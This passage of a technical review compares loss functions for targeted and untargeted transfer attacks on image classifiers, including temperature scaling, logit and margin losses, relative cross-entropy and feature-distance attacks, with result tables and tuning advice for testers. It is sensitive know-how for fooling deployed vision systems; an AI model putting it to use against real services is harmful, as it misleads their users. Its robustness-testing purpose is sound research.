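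They concluded from this that a wider margin on the surrogate helps an image cross the decision boundaries of other models. If cross-entropy saturates at a margin of about 10, a temperature of 5 should let the margin reach about 50 before the loss saturates.

### What temperature changes when only the sign counts

The problem with this explanation is that the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient 500 times as large produces exactly the same step. In the two-class case, temperature changes only the gradient's size, because the gradient always points along W_t − W_nt, where W_nt is the rival class's weight vector. Apart from rounding errors, a sign-based attack would therefore not saturate for this reason in the two-class case, even though that case best illustrates saturation. Weng and colleagues themselves rely on the attack using only the sign when they argue that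 a very high temperature gives nearly the same attack as the logit loss.

With more than two classes, temperature also changes the direction of the gradient, because it changes how the weight is divided among rivals. Suppose the target's logit is 20, its strongest rival's is 10 and the other 998 are 0. At temperature 1, the strongest rival gets 96% of the weight on rivals, about 22,000 times as much as any other rival. At temperature 5, its share is below 1%, though still about seven times as much as any other rival's. As the temperature rises further, all rivals approach equal weight.

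In this limit, every probability approaches 1/1,000, so the gradient on the features approaches −(W_t − W̄)/T, where W̄ is the average weight vector of all classes. Weng and colleagues assume that W̄ is close to zero, which leaves −W_t/T. This has the same sign at every pixel as the gradient of the logit loss. Raising the temperature therefore moves the attack from pushing almost entirely against one rival class to not depending on rival classes.

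Momentum could make gradient size matter again, but only if the attack adds raw gradients to the running total. In the two-class case at temperature 1, an early gradient with a factor near 1 would outweigh about 22,000 later ones at a margin of 10. At temperature 5, the early factor is at most 0.2, and about eight later gradients at that margin would cancel it. However, Weng and colleagues built on Zhao and colleagues' code, which divides each gradient by its size before adding it, so temperature can affect the total only through direction. At a low temperature, the gradient changes direction abruptly whenever a different class becomes the strongest rival, so the total combines gradients that act against several classes. A higher temperature makes these changes more gradual.

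The shrinking gradient alone therefore can't explain why the margin stopped growing in these experiments. The concentration on one rival at a time seems a more likely cause, but the experiments did not separate the effect of the gradient's size from that of its direction.

### Rounding errors

Taking the sign also doesn't help when the computer has rounded the gradient to zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that such errors make cross-entropy attacks overestimate a model's robustness. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class margin above about 17 rounds the target's probability to exactly 1. The gradient on the target's logit is then zero, while the gradient on the rival's logit is small but nonzero, so the attack keeps lowering the rival's logit but no longer raises the target's. In 16-bit arithmetic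 this happens at a margin of about 8. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is still negligible at the margin of 10 where cross-entropy saturated, so rounding probably matters only for a minority of images.

To fix this, they divide the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiply them by a factor t. Before every step, they recompute t to make the important part of the gradient as large as possible. For two classes, the best t is about 1.28, which is equivalent to a temperature of 7.8 when the gap is 10.

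Tests of the rescaled loss used white-box attacks of 100 steps, mostly on models trained to resist attack. One CIFAR-10 defence still classified 79.1% of images correctly under cross-entropy, but only 40.1% under the rescaled loss. Its accuracy was also 40.1% under an older loss that avoids exponentials, which suggests that softmax caused the difference. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 defences in the same test, rescaling lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Recomputing t improved on a fixed value of 1 by at most 0.2 points. These results show that scale can matter even with sign updates, but they don't measure transfer.

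### Three ways to rescale

Weng and colleagues compared three corrections. The simplest divides all logits by a fixed temperature, z_i / T, before computing cross-entropy.

The second divides them by the current gap between the two highest logits:

z_i / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎)

Once the target has the highest logit, its rescaled lead over the strongest rival is exactly 1. Its probability therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731, and the gradient cannot vanish. The tester doesn't need to choose a temperature. Yu and colleagues start from the same division but treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. This matters because, with two classes, the rescaled margin never changes while the target leads, so a gradient that also passed through the divisor would be zero.

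The third correction replaces cross-entropy with the cosine of the angle between the features and the target's class weights:

L = −(W_t · φ) / (‖W_t‖ ‖φ‖)

An attack can lower the logit loss by making the feature vector longer, but this also raises the logit of any other class whose weight vector points partly in the same direction as the features. The cosine loss ignores length, so an attack can lower it only by changing the features' direction.

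### Results after 300 steps

The experiments used the same 1,000 images, four models and budget of 16 levels as the re-test. Every attack used momentum, resizing and smoothing. The rates below are averages over five runs.

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | T = 5 | Top-two margin | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 71.8% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
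| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 29.1% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 43.5% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 10.9% | 37.8% | 39.4% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, all three corrections beat the logit loss, but the gain is much smaller than the logit loss's gain over plain cross-entropy. With VGG-16, a temperature of 5 gives little more than half the transfer of the logit loss, and the cosine version hardly transfers. Weng and colleagues do not explain why the cosine version fails. With Inception-v3, all the losses work too poorly to tell apart.

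Combining temperature 5 with the cosine raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 to 82.4%, and from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 to 61.9%. With VGG-16 as surrogate, the same combination reached only 2.3% on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Combining a fixed temperature with the top-two margin brought no improvement, which Weng and colleagues attribute to their very similar gradient directions.

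They also varied the temperature on its own, again for 300 steps:

| Temperature | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 44.8% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 44.7% | 13.9% |
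| Logit loss | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |

The rates at temperature 100 are within about a point of those for the logit loss, as the algebra predicts. For ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the rates peak at a temperature of 5 or 10, which suggests that some extra weight on the strongest rivals helps. VGG-16 benefits much less and needs a temperature of about 20 just to match the logit loss.

Weng and colleagues link the higher temperature to VGG-16's smaller number of convolutional layers, but the best temperature also depends on how the attack transforms its input. When they projected the image onto random 3D objects before computing each gradient, temperature 5 with VGG-16 as the surrogate now averaged 41.9% over nine victims, compared with 37.7% for the logit loss.

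### Unlikely targets and other tests

The top-two margin does well in the main comparison, and Weng and colleagues recommend it as the one correction that works for all four surrogates. It does much worse when the model assigns the target class a low probability. The rates for attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 were as follows.

| Rank of the target class before the attack | Logit loss | T = 5 | T = 10 | Top-two margin | Cosine |
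|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 83.7% | 91.3% | 89.0% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| 200th | 74.5% | 77.1% | 81.0% | 61.3% | 80.3% |
| 1,000th | 52.4% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 23.0% | 66.3% |

A possible reason is that the divisor becomes very small whenever two classes are nearly tied. A gap of 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, which did badly in the other experiment. An unlikely target may go through more near-ties as its score rises, though Weng and colleagues did not examine this.

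They also tested plain cross-entropy here, and it reached 77.4% for the second-ranked class and 7.0% for the last. Zhao and colleagues had reported 89.9% and 25.1% for what appears to be the same test. The two papers' figures for the logit loss agree to within two points, so the comparison with the logit loss is more reliable than the one with cross-entropy.

On Google Cloud Vision, the targeted success rates over 100 images were 16% for the logit loss, 15% for temperature 5 and 12% for the top-two margin. These differences are too small to rank the three methods.

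Temperature helped more clearly in attacks that train a network to generate perturbations for one target class. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, cross-entropy averaged 76.0% success on the four victims at temperature 1 and 90.2% at temperature 5. Training combines gradients from many images, so their relative sizes matter, and at temperature 1 the images that already reach the target contribute almost nothing. The original argument about vanishing gradients fits this case better than it fits an attack that takes sign steps on a single image.

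### Adjusting for the spread of the logits

The best temperature differs between surrogates, so Weng, Luo and Li (2024, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*) tried to compute it from the logits. They found that the highest logit's lead over the average varies widely between images on the same model, and that the standard deviation of the logits also varies between models.

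Their first attempt standardised the logits by subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ and a constant. Subtracting the mean has no effect on softmax, so this only divides by a multiple of σ. It beat the logit loss but mostly did worse than a fixed temperature. The final method divides every logit by

C = (z₍₁₎ − μ) / (σ · T)

with T set to 2. C acts as the temperature. Because T is in the denominator, raising T makes the probabilities sharper, the opposite of what a higher temperature usually does.

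Suppose a surrogate has 1,000 classes, and the logits of every class except the target have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. C is about 4.8 when the target's logit is 20, 8.4 when it is 40, and 13.4 when it is 100. C can't exceed 15.8, because one value among 1,000 can lie at most 31.6 standard deviations above their mean. The method is therefore roughly a temperature that rises during the attack, within the range where fixed temperatures worked well in the 2023 experiments.

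The 2024 experiments used a variant of random resizing and averaged targeted success over 16 models, including the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Logit loss | T = 5 | T = 10 | Top-two margin | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
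| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

The normalised version beats the best alternative by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three surrogates and scores slightly lower on the fourth. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the same method with the same kind of resizing scored lower in a second comparison in the same paper than in the first. It scored 59.6% on the adversarially trained surrogate, 1.0 points lower, and 25.3% on DenseNet-121, 0.8 points lower. The DenseNet-121 score is below that of a fixed temperature of 10. The normalised version's lead over the logit loss is more certain.

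When the attack also mixed features of unaltered images into the surrogate's layers, the normalised version's gain over the logit loss grew to 4.2 points on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 4.3 on DenseNet-121, but did not grow on the other two surrogates. The normalised version did slightly worse than the logit loss on all four surrogates when the attack instead averaged gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values. Weng and colleagues suspect this is because darkening the copies changes the magnitude of the features.

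The adversarial optimisation scheme in *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* also transforms the logits before they enter the loss. It is meant to correct both the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of the combined Poincaré and triplet loss. The paper reports considerable improvements in targeted transfer, including for unlikely targets and against defended models. With sign steps and normalised momentum, any improvement would again have to come from a better gradient direction.

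### Losses and re-tests since 2024

Newer targeted attacks tend to keep one of these losses and add to it. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) attacks classifiers of remote-sensing images with the logit loss plus a penalty on high-frequency detail in the perturbation. It avoids cross-entropy, again because softmax saturates. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes an attack that suppresses all the labels in which the surrogate has high confidence, which spreads the push over several rivals more directly.

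*Everywhere Attack* (2025) summarises the argument about margins but changes the input rather than the loss, optimising towards the target class in many regions of the image at once. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, this attack averaged 36.4% on the 12 models and defences other than the ResNet-50 surrogate. Mixing in clean features averaged 32.4%, the logit loss 11.2%, the margin attack of Weng and colleagues 11.0%, and the Poincaré loss with the triplet term 4.3%.

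These results suggest that changing the input or the features matters much more than rescaling the logits, which is plausible because the differences are so large. It is doubtful that rescaling has no advantage over the logit loss, as the results also suggest. On the surrogate itself, the logit loss succeeded on only 57.2% of images and the margin attack on 56.5%, whereas in the 2024 experiments every attack with the logit loss reached at least 97.6% white-box on a ResNet-50. Something in the benchmark's settings evidently kept both attacks from working well even on the model they were optimised for. The benchmark also doesn't specify which of the three corrections it tested.

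### Choosing a temperature for a new surrogate

Setting the temperature too low hurts transfer much more than setting it too high. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a temperature of 1 scores 35 points below the best setting, while a temperature of 100 scores 5.5 points below it. Across the 12 pairs of models in Weng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a temperature of 20 was at most half a point below the logit loss and up to 2.7 points above it. A temperature of 10 did better for the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates but was about two points below the logit loss for two of the VGG-16 pairs. A temperature of 10 to 20 is therefore a reasonable starting range for an unfamiliar surrogate.

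To improve on that, a tester can compare temperatures of about 2, 5, 10 and 20 with the logit loss, using a second model with a different architecture as a practice victim. The model under test should not be used in this comparison, since tuning on it would make the result look better than a real black-box attack. The comparison has to be repeated if the input transformation or the surrogate's weights change. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, whose logits may be on a different scale from those of the 2023 models.

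The temperature that works best in a short run is too low for a longer one. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, temperature 2 was the best setting after 20 steps, at 34.2%, but was 10 points behind temperature 5 after 300 steps.

If the temperature is too low, transfer stops improving early, even though the attack succeeds on the surrogate. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the transfer rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps were 1.8%, 1.9% and 1.6% at temperature 2, and 3.6%, 12.7% and 13.8% at temperature 20. The logit margin on the surrogate should level off at about the same time as transfer, and one other class should hold most of the probability not assigned to the target. The tester can check both without a victim model. A temperature that is too high is harder to notice, because the attack still works and gives the same results as the logit loss.

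## Normalised cross-entropy and the rank of the true class

As the temperature rises, cross-entropy depends less on which rival classes are strongest, and its gradient with respect to the logits approaches a fixed direction. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) reached the same direction without a temperature by subtracting the average cross-entropy over all classes from the cross-entropy of the true class. They wanted an untargeted attack that pushes the true class as far down the model's ranking as possible, rather than just out of first place.

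### Three losses with similar names

Zhang and colleagues call their loss relative cross-entropy but also describe it as a normalised cross-entropy, the name Gu and colleagues use in their survey. The loss is not directly connected to the normalised logit calibration of Weng and colleagues, which divides the logits by a measure of their spread before computing ordinary cross-entropy.

It also differs from relativistic cross-entropy, which Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced three years earlier. Both papers abbreviate their loss to RCE. The relativistic version subtracts the logits a of the unaltered image from the logits a′ of the altered one, and computes cross-entropy on the differences:

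L = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

An untargeted attack raises this loss for the true class y. At the start, all the differences are zero, so softmax gives every class the same probability, and the gradient equals that of relative cross-entropy. Later, the relativistic loss puts more weight on the classes whose logits have risen most since the start.

Naseer and colleagues argued that their relativistic loss gives larger gradients than cross-entropy. Gradient size makes no difference to an attack that takes sign steps on one image, but it does matter when training a network to generate perturbations, which is how they used the loss. They trained the generator on paintings, with a ResNet-152 as surrogate. With cross-entropy, the attack changed the predictions for 66.5% of ImageNet images on DenseNet-121 and 79.2% on VGG-16. With the relativistic loss, these figures rose to 75.2%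 and 87.0%. Their targeted version adds the cross-entropy of the unaltered image to that of the altered one. The added term does not depend on the perturbation, so the generator is in effect trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Interest class rank

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a new measure of success, the interest class rank. This is the position of the class of interest when the model's outputs after the attack are sorted from highest to lowest. In an untargeted attack, the class of interest is the true class, and a higher number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the target class, and the best value is 1.

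The usual success rate counts an untargeted attack as successful whether the true class drops to second place or to 900th. The rank of the true class can still distinguish two attacks that both succeed on 99% of images. The rank on a single image also shows whether the attack would succeed under any stricter criterion. For example, a true class at rank 20 is outside the top 10 but inside the top 30. An average rank doesn't show this, because a few images with ranks in the hundreds can produce the same average as many images with moderate ranks.

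A large difference in rank near the middle of the list can also reflect a fairly small difference in the logit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the highest logit of DenseNet-121 on an ImageNet image averages about 16, while all 1,000 logits have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the logits roughly follow a bell curve, the true class's logit must fall by about 14 from 16 to reach rank 221, but only by about another 2 to reach rank 483.

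If an attack removed all evidence of the true class and left its rank to chance, the average rank would be about 500, the middle of the list. For the average to go much beyond that, the altered images have to contain evidence against the true class.

### Why the gradient never changes

With K classes, relative cross-entropy is

L(x, y) = CE(x, y) − (1/K) Σₖ CE(x, k)

where CE(x, k) is the cross-entropy for class k. Each cross-entropy equals −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the second part is the same for every class. It appears once in the first term and once in the average, so it cancels. What remains is

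L(x, y) = z̄ − z_y

where z̄ is the mean of all the logits. The exponentials have disappeared, and with them the dependence on the model's confidence. The gradient on the logits is 1/K for every class, minus 1 for the chosen class. On ImageNet this is −0.999 for the chosen class and 0.001 for each of the other 999, at every step of the attack.

### Three gradients at one point

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three classes whose logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, which give probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The first class is the true one. They compare relative cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy and with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the true class's logit.

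| Loss | Gradient on the logits | Same direction, with −1 for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36, 0.29, 0.07 | −1, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 |

The margin loss takes the shortest route to the nearest decision boundary, which is the one with the second class, and cross-entropy takes nearly the same route. Relative cross-entropy moves directly away from the true class without favouring either of the other classes. If the second class became more probable, the gradient of cross-entropy would put more weight on that class, while the gradients of the margin loss and relative cross-entropy would stay the same.

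This slows the attack at the start. For each unit that the true class's logit loses, the second class gains 1 unit with the margin loss, 0.8 with cross-entropy and 0.5 with relative cross-entropy, so the second class takes longest to overtake the true class with relative cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that relative cross-entropy is slower than cross-entropy in the very early steps, so a test that allows only a few steps will underrate it.

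The example assumes the attack can change the logits directly. In practice it changes pixels, each of which affects many logits, so the best direction for the logits is only a guide to the best change in the image.

### How temperature links the three

At a very high temperature, all classes have nearly the same probability, so the cross-entropy gradient has almost the same direction as the relative cross-entropy gradient. At a very low temperature, nearly all the weight among the wrong classes goes to the most probable one, so the gradient has almost the same direction as the margin loss gradient. Cross-entropy at temperature 1 lies between the two.

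In a white-box test on ResNet-50, the true class's average rank rose with temperature, from 347 at a temperature of 1/8 to 753 at 1, 947 at 2 and 999.6 at 8. With relative cross-entropy, the true class ranked last, at 1,000, on every image, which confirms the link at high temperatures.

The result at low temperatures is less clear, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the margin loss. Its average rank is 391.40 in the main white-box comparison, 390.00 in two other tables, and 55.53 in the table on temperature. The third figure changes the conclusion, because the rank at a temperature of 1/100 was 76.89, which is close to 55.53 but far from 390. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Rounding could account for the low rank at 1/100, since this temperature multiplies every logit by 100. If the true class leads by little more than 1 in the original logits, 32-bit arithmetic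 then rounds every other class's probability to zero, which leaves the attack with no gradient. This rounding could not account for 55.53, because the margin loss has no softmax.

A higher temperature always improved the rank in this test, but it does not always improve transfer. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, targeted transfer from ResNet-50 peaked at a moderate temperature. Relative cross-entropy corresponds to an infinite temperature, so it loses whatever the attack gains from putting extra weight on the strongest rival classes.

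### Almost the logit loss

The targeted version lowers z̄ − z_t, where t is the target class. If the logits always sum to zero, z̄ is zero and this is the logit loss, −z_t.

Zhang and colleagues found that the sum of the logits is very close to zero. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's logits summed to 0.01 on average, while their absolute values summed to about 1,830. The sum stayed near zero on adversarial images too, so an attack can hardly change it, and the gradient of z̄ with respect to the pixels must be very small. Weng and colleagues made an equivalent assumption, that the average of the class weight vectors is close to zero.

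The logits probably sum to nearly zero because the model is trained with cross-entropy, whose gradient entries always sum to zero and so never push all the logits up or down together. When Zhang and colleagues changed the training loss so that the entries no longer summed to zero, the sum of the logits grew without limit and training failed. They consider a zero-sum gradient necessary for keeping the logit sum near zero, but probably not sufficient. The sum stayed near zero with different initial weights and with unbalanced training data.

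The two losses differ only where an attack can change the sum of the logits. In the opening section's example, raising pixel B changes the three logits by +0.01, +0.03 and −0.01, which raises their mean by 0.01. An untargeted attack that only lowered the first logit would lower B. Relative cross-entropy would leave B unchanged, because the first logit rises by the same amount as the mean. Few pixels behave like B in trained ImageNet classifiers.

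Zhang and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of the logit loss, but their tables do not include the logit loss. The following comparison uses the results of Zhao and colleagues on the same 1,000 images. Both attacks had a budget of 16 and used momentum, resizing and smoothing. The step size was 4 for relative cross-entropy and 2 for the logit loss.

| Surrogate and victim | Relative cross-entropy, 200 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
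|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 39.8% | 38.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 | 8.9% | 7.6% |

The differences are at most 2.9 points and go in both directions, as expected from two nearly identical losses with slightly different settings. For targeted attacks, relative cross-entropy is therefore not a separate improvement that a tester could add to the logit loss.

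### Untargeted results

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 20 steps and the same three devices, the average rank of the true class and the untargeted success rate were as follows.

| Victim | Margin loss | Cross-entropy | Relative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 78 / 98.1% | 221 / 99.3% | 483 / 99.2% |
| VGG-16 | 77 / 97.4% | 214 / 98.4% | 431 / 98.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 82 / 98.2% | 249 / 99.4% | 518 / 99.0% |
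| MobileNet-v2 | 85 / 95.6% | 194 / 98.2% | 366 / 98.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 39 / 76.8% | 90 / 82.4% | 142 / 83.0% |

Relative cross-entropy roughly doubles the rank of the true class on most victim models but hardly changes the success rate. On DenseNet-121 the rank is 483, about what chance would give if the model detected no trace of the true class. With cross-entropy, the victim model usually still detects some trace of it.

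The success rates are similar even when they are well below 100%, as in the plain attack without the three devices. On DenseNet-121, relative cross-entropy raised the rank from 34 to 72, but success only from 75.4% to 75.8%. The margin loss had the lowest rank, 15, and the highest success rate, 76.5%. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, relative cross-entropy raised the rank from 68 to 129 and lowered success from 86.7% to 85.3%. Relative cross-entropy pushes the true class further down the ranking on images that already fool the victim, but it does not reliably increase the number of images that do.

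With a budget of 4 intensity levels instead of 16, relative cross-entropy still ranked the true class last on every image in the white-box setting, compared with an average rank of 629 for cross-entropy and 277 for the margin loss. The effect also partly survives changes to the finished image. Doubling the brightness of the adversarial images reduced the average rank from 1,000 to 898 with relative cross-entropy and from 753 to 489 with cross-entropy. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead reduced the averages to 201 and 71, respectively.

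### Targeted results

In targeted attacks, the new loss improves the success rate itself. The table compares it with the Poincaré loss and triplet term on success rate and average rank of the target class, after 200 steps with ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Relative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 100% / 1.00 | 100% / 1.00 | 98.9% / 1.01 |
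| DenseNet-121 | 38.2% / 22 | 55.3% / 14 | 70.2% / 4.5 |
| VGG-16 | 26.5% / 46 | 37.2% / 40 | 59.8% / 7.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% / 24 | 53.7% / 18 | 74.0% / 3.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 10.6% / 93 | 14.8% / 76 | 27.5% / 31 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.4% / 246 | 6.7% / 215 | 9.3% / 157 |

Every success counts as rank 1, so the rank adds information only about the failures. On DenseNet-121, the images that missed the target had an average target rank of about 35 with cross-entropy and 13 with relative cross-entropy. Relative cross-entropy has fewer failures, and on average they are closer to succeeding.

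The slightly lower white-box success is consistent with the formula. The loss raises the target's logit relative to the average over all classes and does not single out the highest competing logit, so the logit of a similar class can also rise and stay above the target's. With 1.1% failures, an average rank of 1.01 means that the target ranked second on most of the failed images.

Adding DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 81.7% with relative cross-entropy, 54.9% with cross-entropy and 48.7% with the Poincaré loss. Relative cross-entropy also did better on two vision transformers, succeeding on 49% and 54% of images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as surrogate, compared with 42% and 41% for cross-entropy.

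Concentrating on one rival class at a time cannot be the main reason cross-entropy transfers poorly, because the margin loss puts all its weight on one rival and transfers better. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the margin loss succeeded on 38.3% of images and cross-entropy on only 15.7%. Lowering the temperature should make cross-entropy more like the margin loss, but it reduced transfer for the same pair of models in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

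The size of the gradient can't be the whole explanation either. The plain attack has no momentum and uses only the gradient's signs, yet the margin loss still beat cross-entropy by 4.6% to 0.9%. Rounding of probabilities may be the cause, since it affects cross-entropy but not the margin loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic could.

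### Results with fewer classes

Relative cross-entropy helps less on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Zhang and colleagues tested it there with a ResNet-50 surrogate and four victim models, using momentum alone. In untargeted attacks, it raised the average rank of the true class from 5.2–6.8 to 6.8–8.5 but lowered success on all four victims, with the largest drop on VGG-19, from 98.4% to 96.1%. In targeted attacks, it raised success by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points over cross-entropy.

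On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rank roughly doubled on each victim, from about 24 or 25 to between 44 and 52, and untargeted success rose by 0.3 to 2.7 points. Targeted success rose from 11.4% to 22.2% on a ResNet-20 and from 13.6% to 17.7% on VGG-19. In targeted tests on both datasets, the Poincaré loss did worse than cross-entropy on all four victims, so its advantage on ImageNet did not carry over. The number of classes may explain some of the difference in results between the datasets, but the images and networks also differ.

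### Does strength on the surrogate help transfer?

Zhang and colleagues also argue against the common belief that an attack must give up white-box strength to transfer. The belief rests largely on the observation that the iterative attack beats the single-step attack on the surrogate but transfers less well. They point out that researchers usually set the number of steps to the budget divided by the step size. A pixel then uses its full budget only if its gradient never changes sign, so the iterative attack makes a smaller overall change than the single-step attack. When they kept the step size fixed and allowed more steps, the iterative attack eventually transferred better than the single-step attack. A larger step size also helped. An earlier version of the paper attributed the iterative attack's weaker transfer to too few steps, but the published version attributes it to small steps.

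This is good evidence against a necessary trade-off. The evidence that strength on the surrogate carries over to the victim is weaker. The margin loss, cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy come in the same order by untargeted rank on the surrogate and on every victim, and more steps raised the rank on both surrogate and victims.

But white-box rank does not explain most of the variation in transfer. With relative cross-entropy, the true class ranked practically last on ResNet-50 whether or not the attack used momentum, resizing and smoothing, but on DenseNet-121 it ranked 483 with them and 72 without. In the targeted tests, the loss with the lowest white-box success transferred best, and two losses with perfect white-box success differed by 17 points in success rate on DenseNet-121. White-box strength is therefore a poor basis for choosing between losses once all of them nearly always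 succeed on the surrogate.

Comparing the losses also cannot show that strength causes transfer. Relative cross-entropy moves the logits in a different direction from the other two, and this direction could help the attack on each model independently. A better test would compare images attacked with the same loss and perturbation size, but where the true class ranks differently on the surrogate.

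### When a worse rank matters

If a system acts only on its highest-scoring label, whether the true class ranks 221st or 483rd makes no difference. Success rate is then the right measure, and by that measure the untargeted results give almost no reason to prefer relative cross-entropy over cross-entropy.

The true class's rank matters when a system or its user looks beyond the top label. Google Cloud Vision, for instance, returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. Zhao and colleagues counted an untargeted success only if the true class was missing from the returned list. By this standard, the adversarial images from their targeted attacks succeeded 51% of the time with cross-entropy, 44% with the Poincaré loss and 51% with the logit loss. Rank also matters when a photo search matches any of the top five labels, or when a person chooses from a list of suggestions.

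Even then, a tester who knows that the system uses the top ten labels should report the share of images whose true class falls outside them, rather than the average rank. If the cut-off is unknown, success rates at several cut-offs, such as 1, 5, 10 and 100, are more informative than an average, which a few extreme images can dominate.

A low rank for the true class also does not show how serious the error is. A photograph of one dog breed may be labelled as another breed while its true class falls to 500th place. The seriousness depends on the new label, and one simple measure of it is the rank that label had before the attack. In the white-box test on ResNet-50, this rank averaged 21 with the margin loss, 160 with cross-entropy and 571 with relative cross-entropy, so the margin loss usually produced a label that was already fairly near the top of the model's ranking. An attack aimed at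 the least likely class scored 889, although it left the true class at an average rank of only 491.

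## Distances between internal features

The losses so far all use class scores, so the surrogate needs a classifier and the victim should use roughly the same classes. Many victims don't share those classes. An object detector returns boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a multimodal language model answers questions about an image in free text. Some useful surrogates have no classifier, such as CLIP, an open model trained to match images with captions, whose image encoder outputs a feature vector instead of class scores.

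A tester can measure distances between features inside the surrogate. This assumes that models with different outputs still compute similar internal features. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) assumes that the tester knows neither the victim nor its task. Its loss makes an image's features less similar to those of its own caption and more similar to those of other captions.

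### Pushing features away from the unaltered image

Let f(x) be the surrogate's features for image x at some chosen layer. The simplest untargeted objective is to raise

D(x′) = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The gradient of D with respect to the features is 2(f(x′) − f(x)), which is zero when x′ = x. The basic attack starts from the unaltered image, so with this loss alone it would never move. It needs a random starting perturbation or a second term in the loss. Gu and colleagues describe a 2018 attack that adds feature distances at several layers to an ordinary classification loss. They also describe the intermediate-level attack, which starts from a finished adversarial example x′ and looks for a new image x″ that raises the dot product

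(f(x″) − f(x)) · (f(x′) − f(x))

This pushes the features further in a direction that already misled the surrogate.

Squared distance also weights every feature equally, so an attack can increase it by distorting features that hardly affect the prediction. The feature importance-aware attack instead lowers a weighted sum of the features, Σ wᵢfᵢ(x′). Each weight is the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to that feature, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image.

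Wang and colleagues ran these attacks from a ResNet-50, with momentum as the usual starting point. The untargeted success rates were as follows.

| Loss | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Intermediate-level attack | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% |
| Importance weights | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| Pixel2Feature attack | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
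| Blackbox feature-driven attack | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

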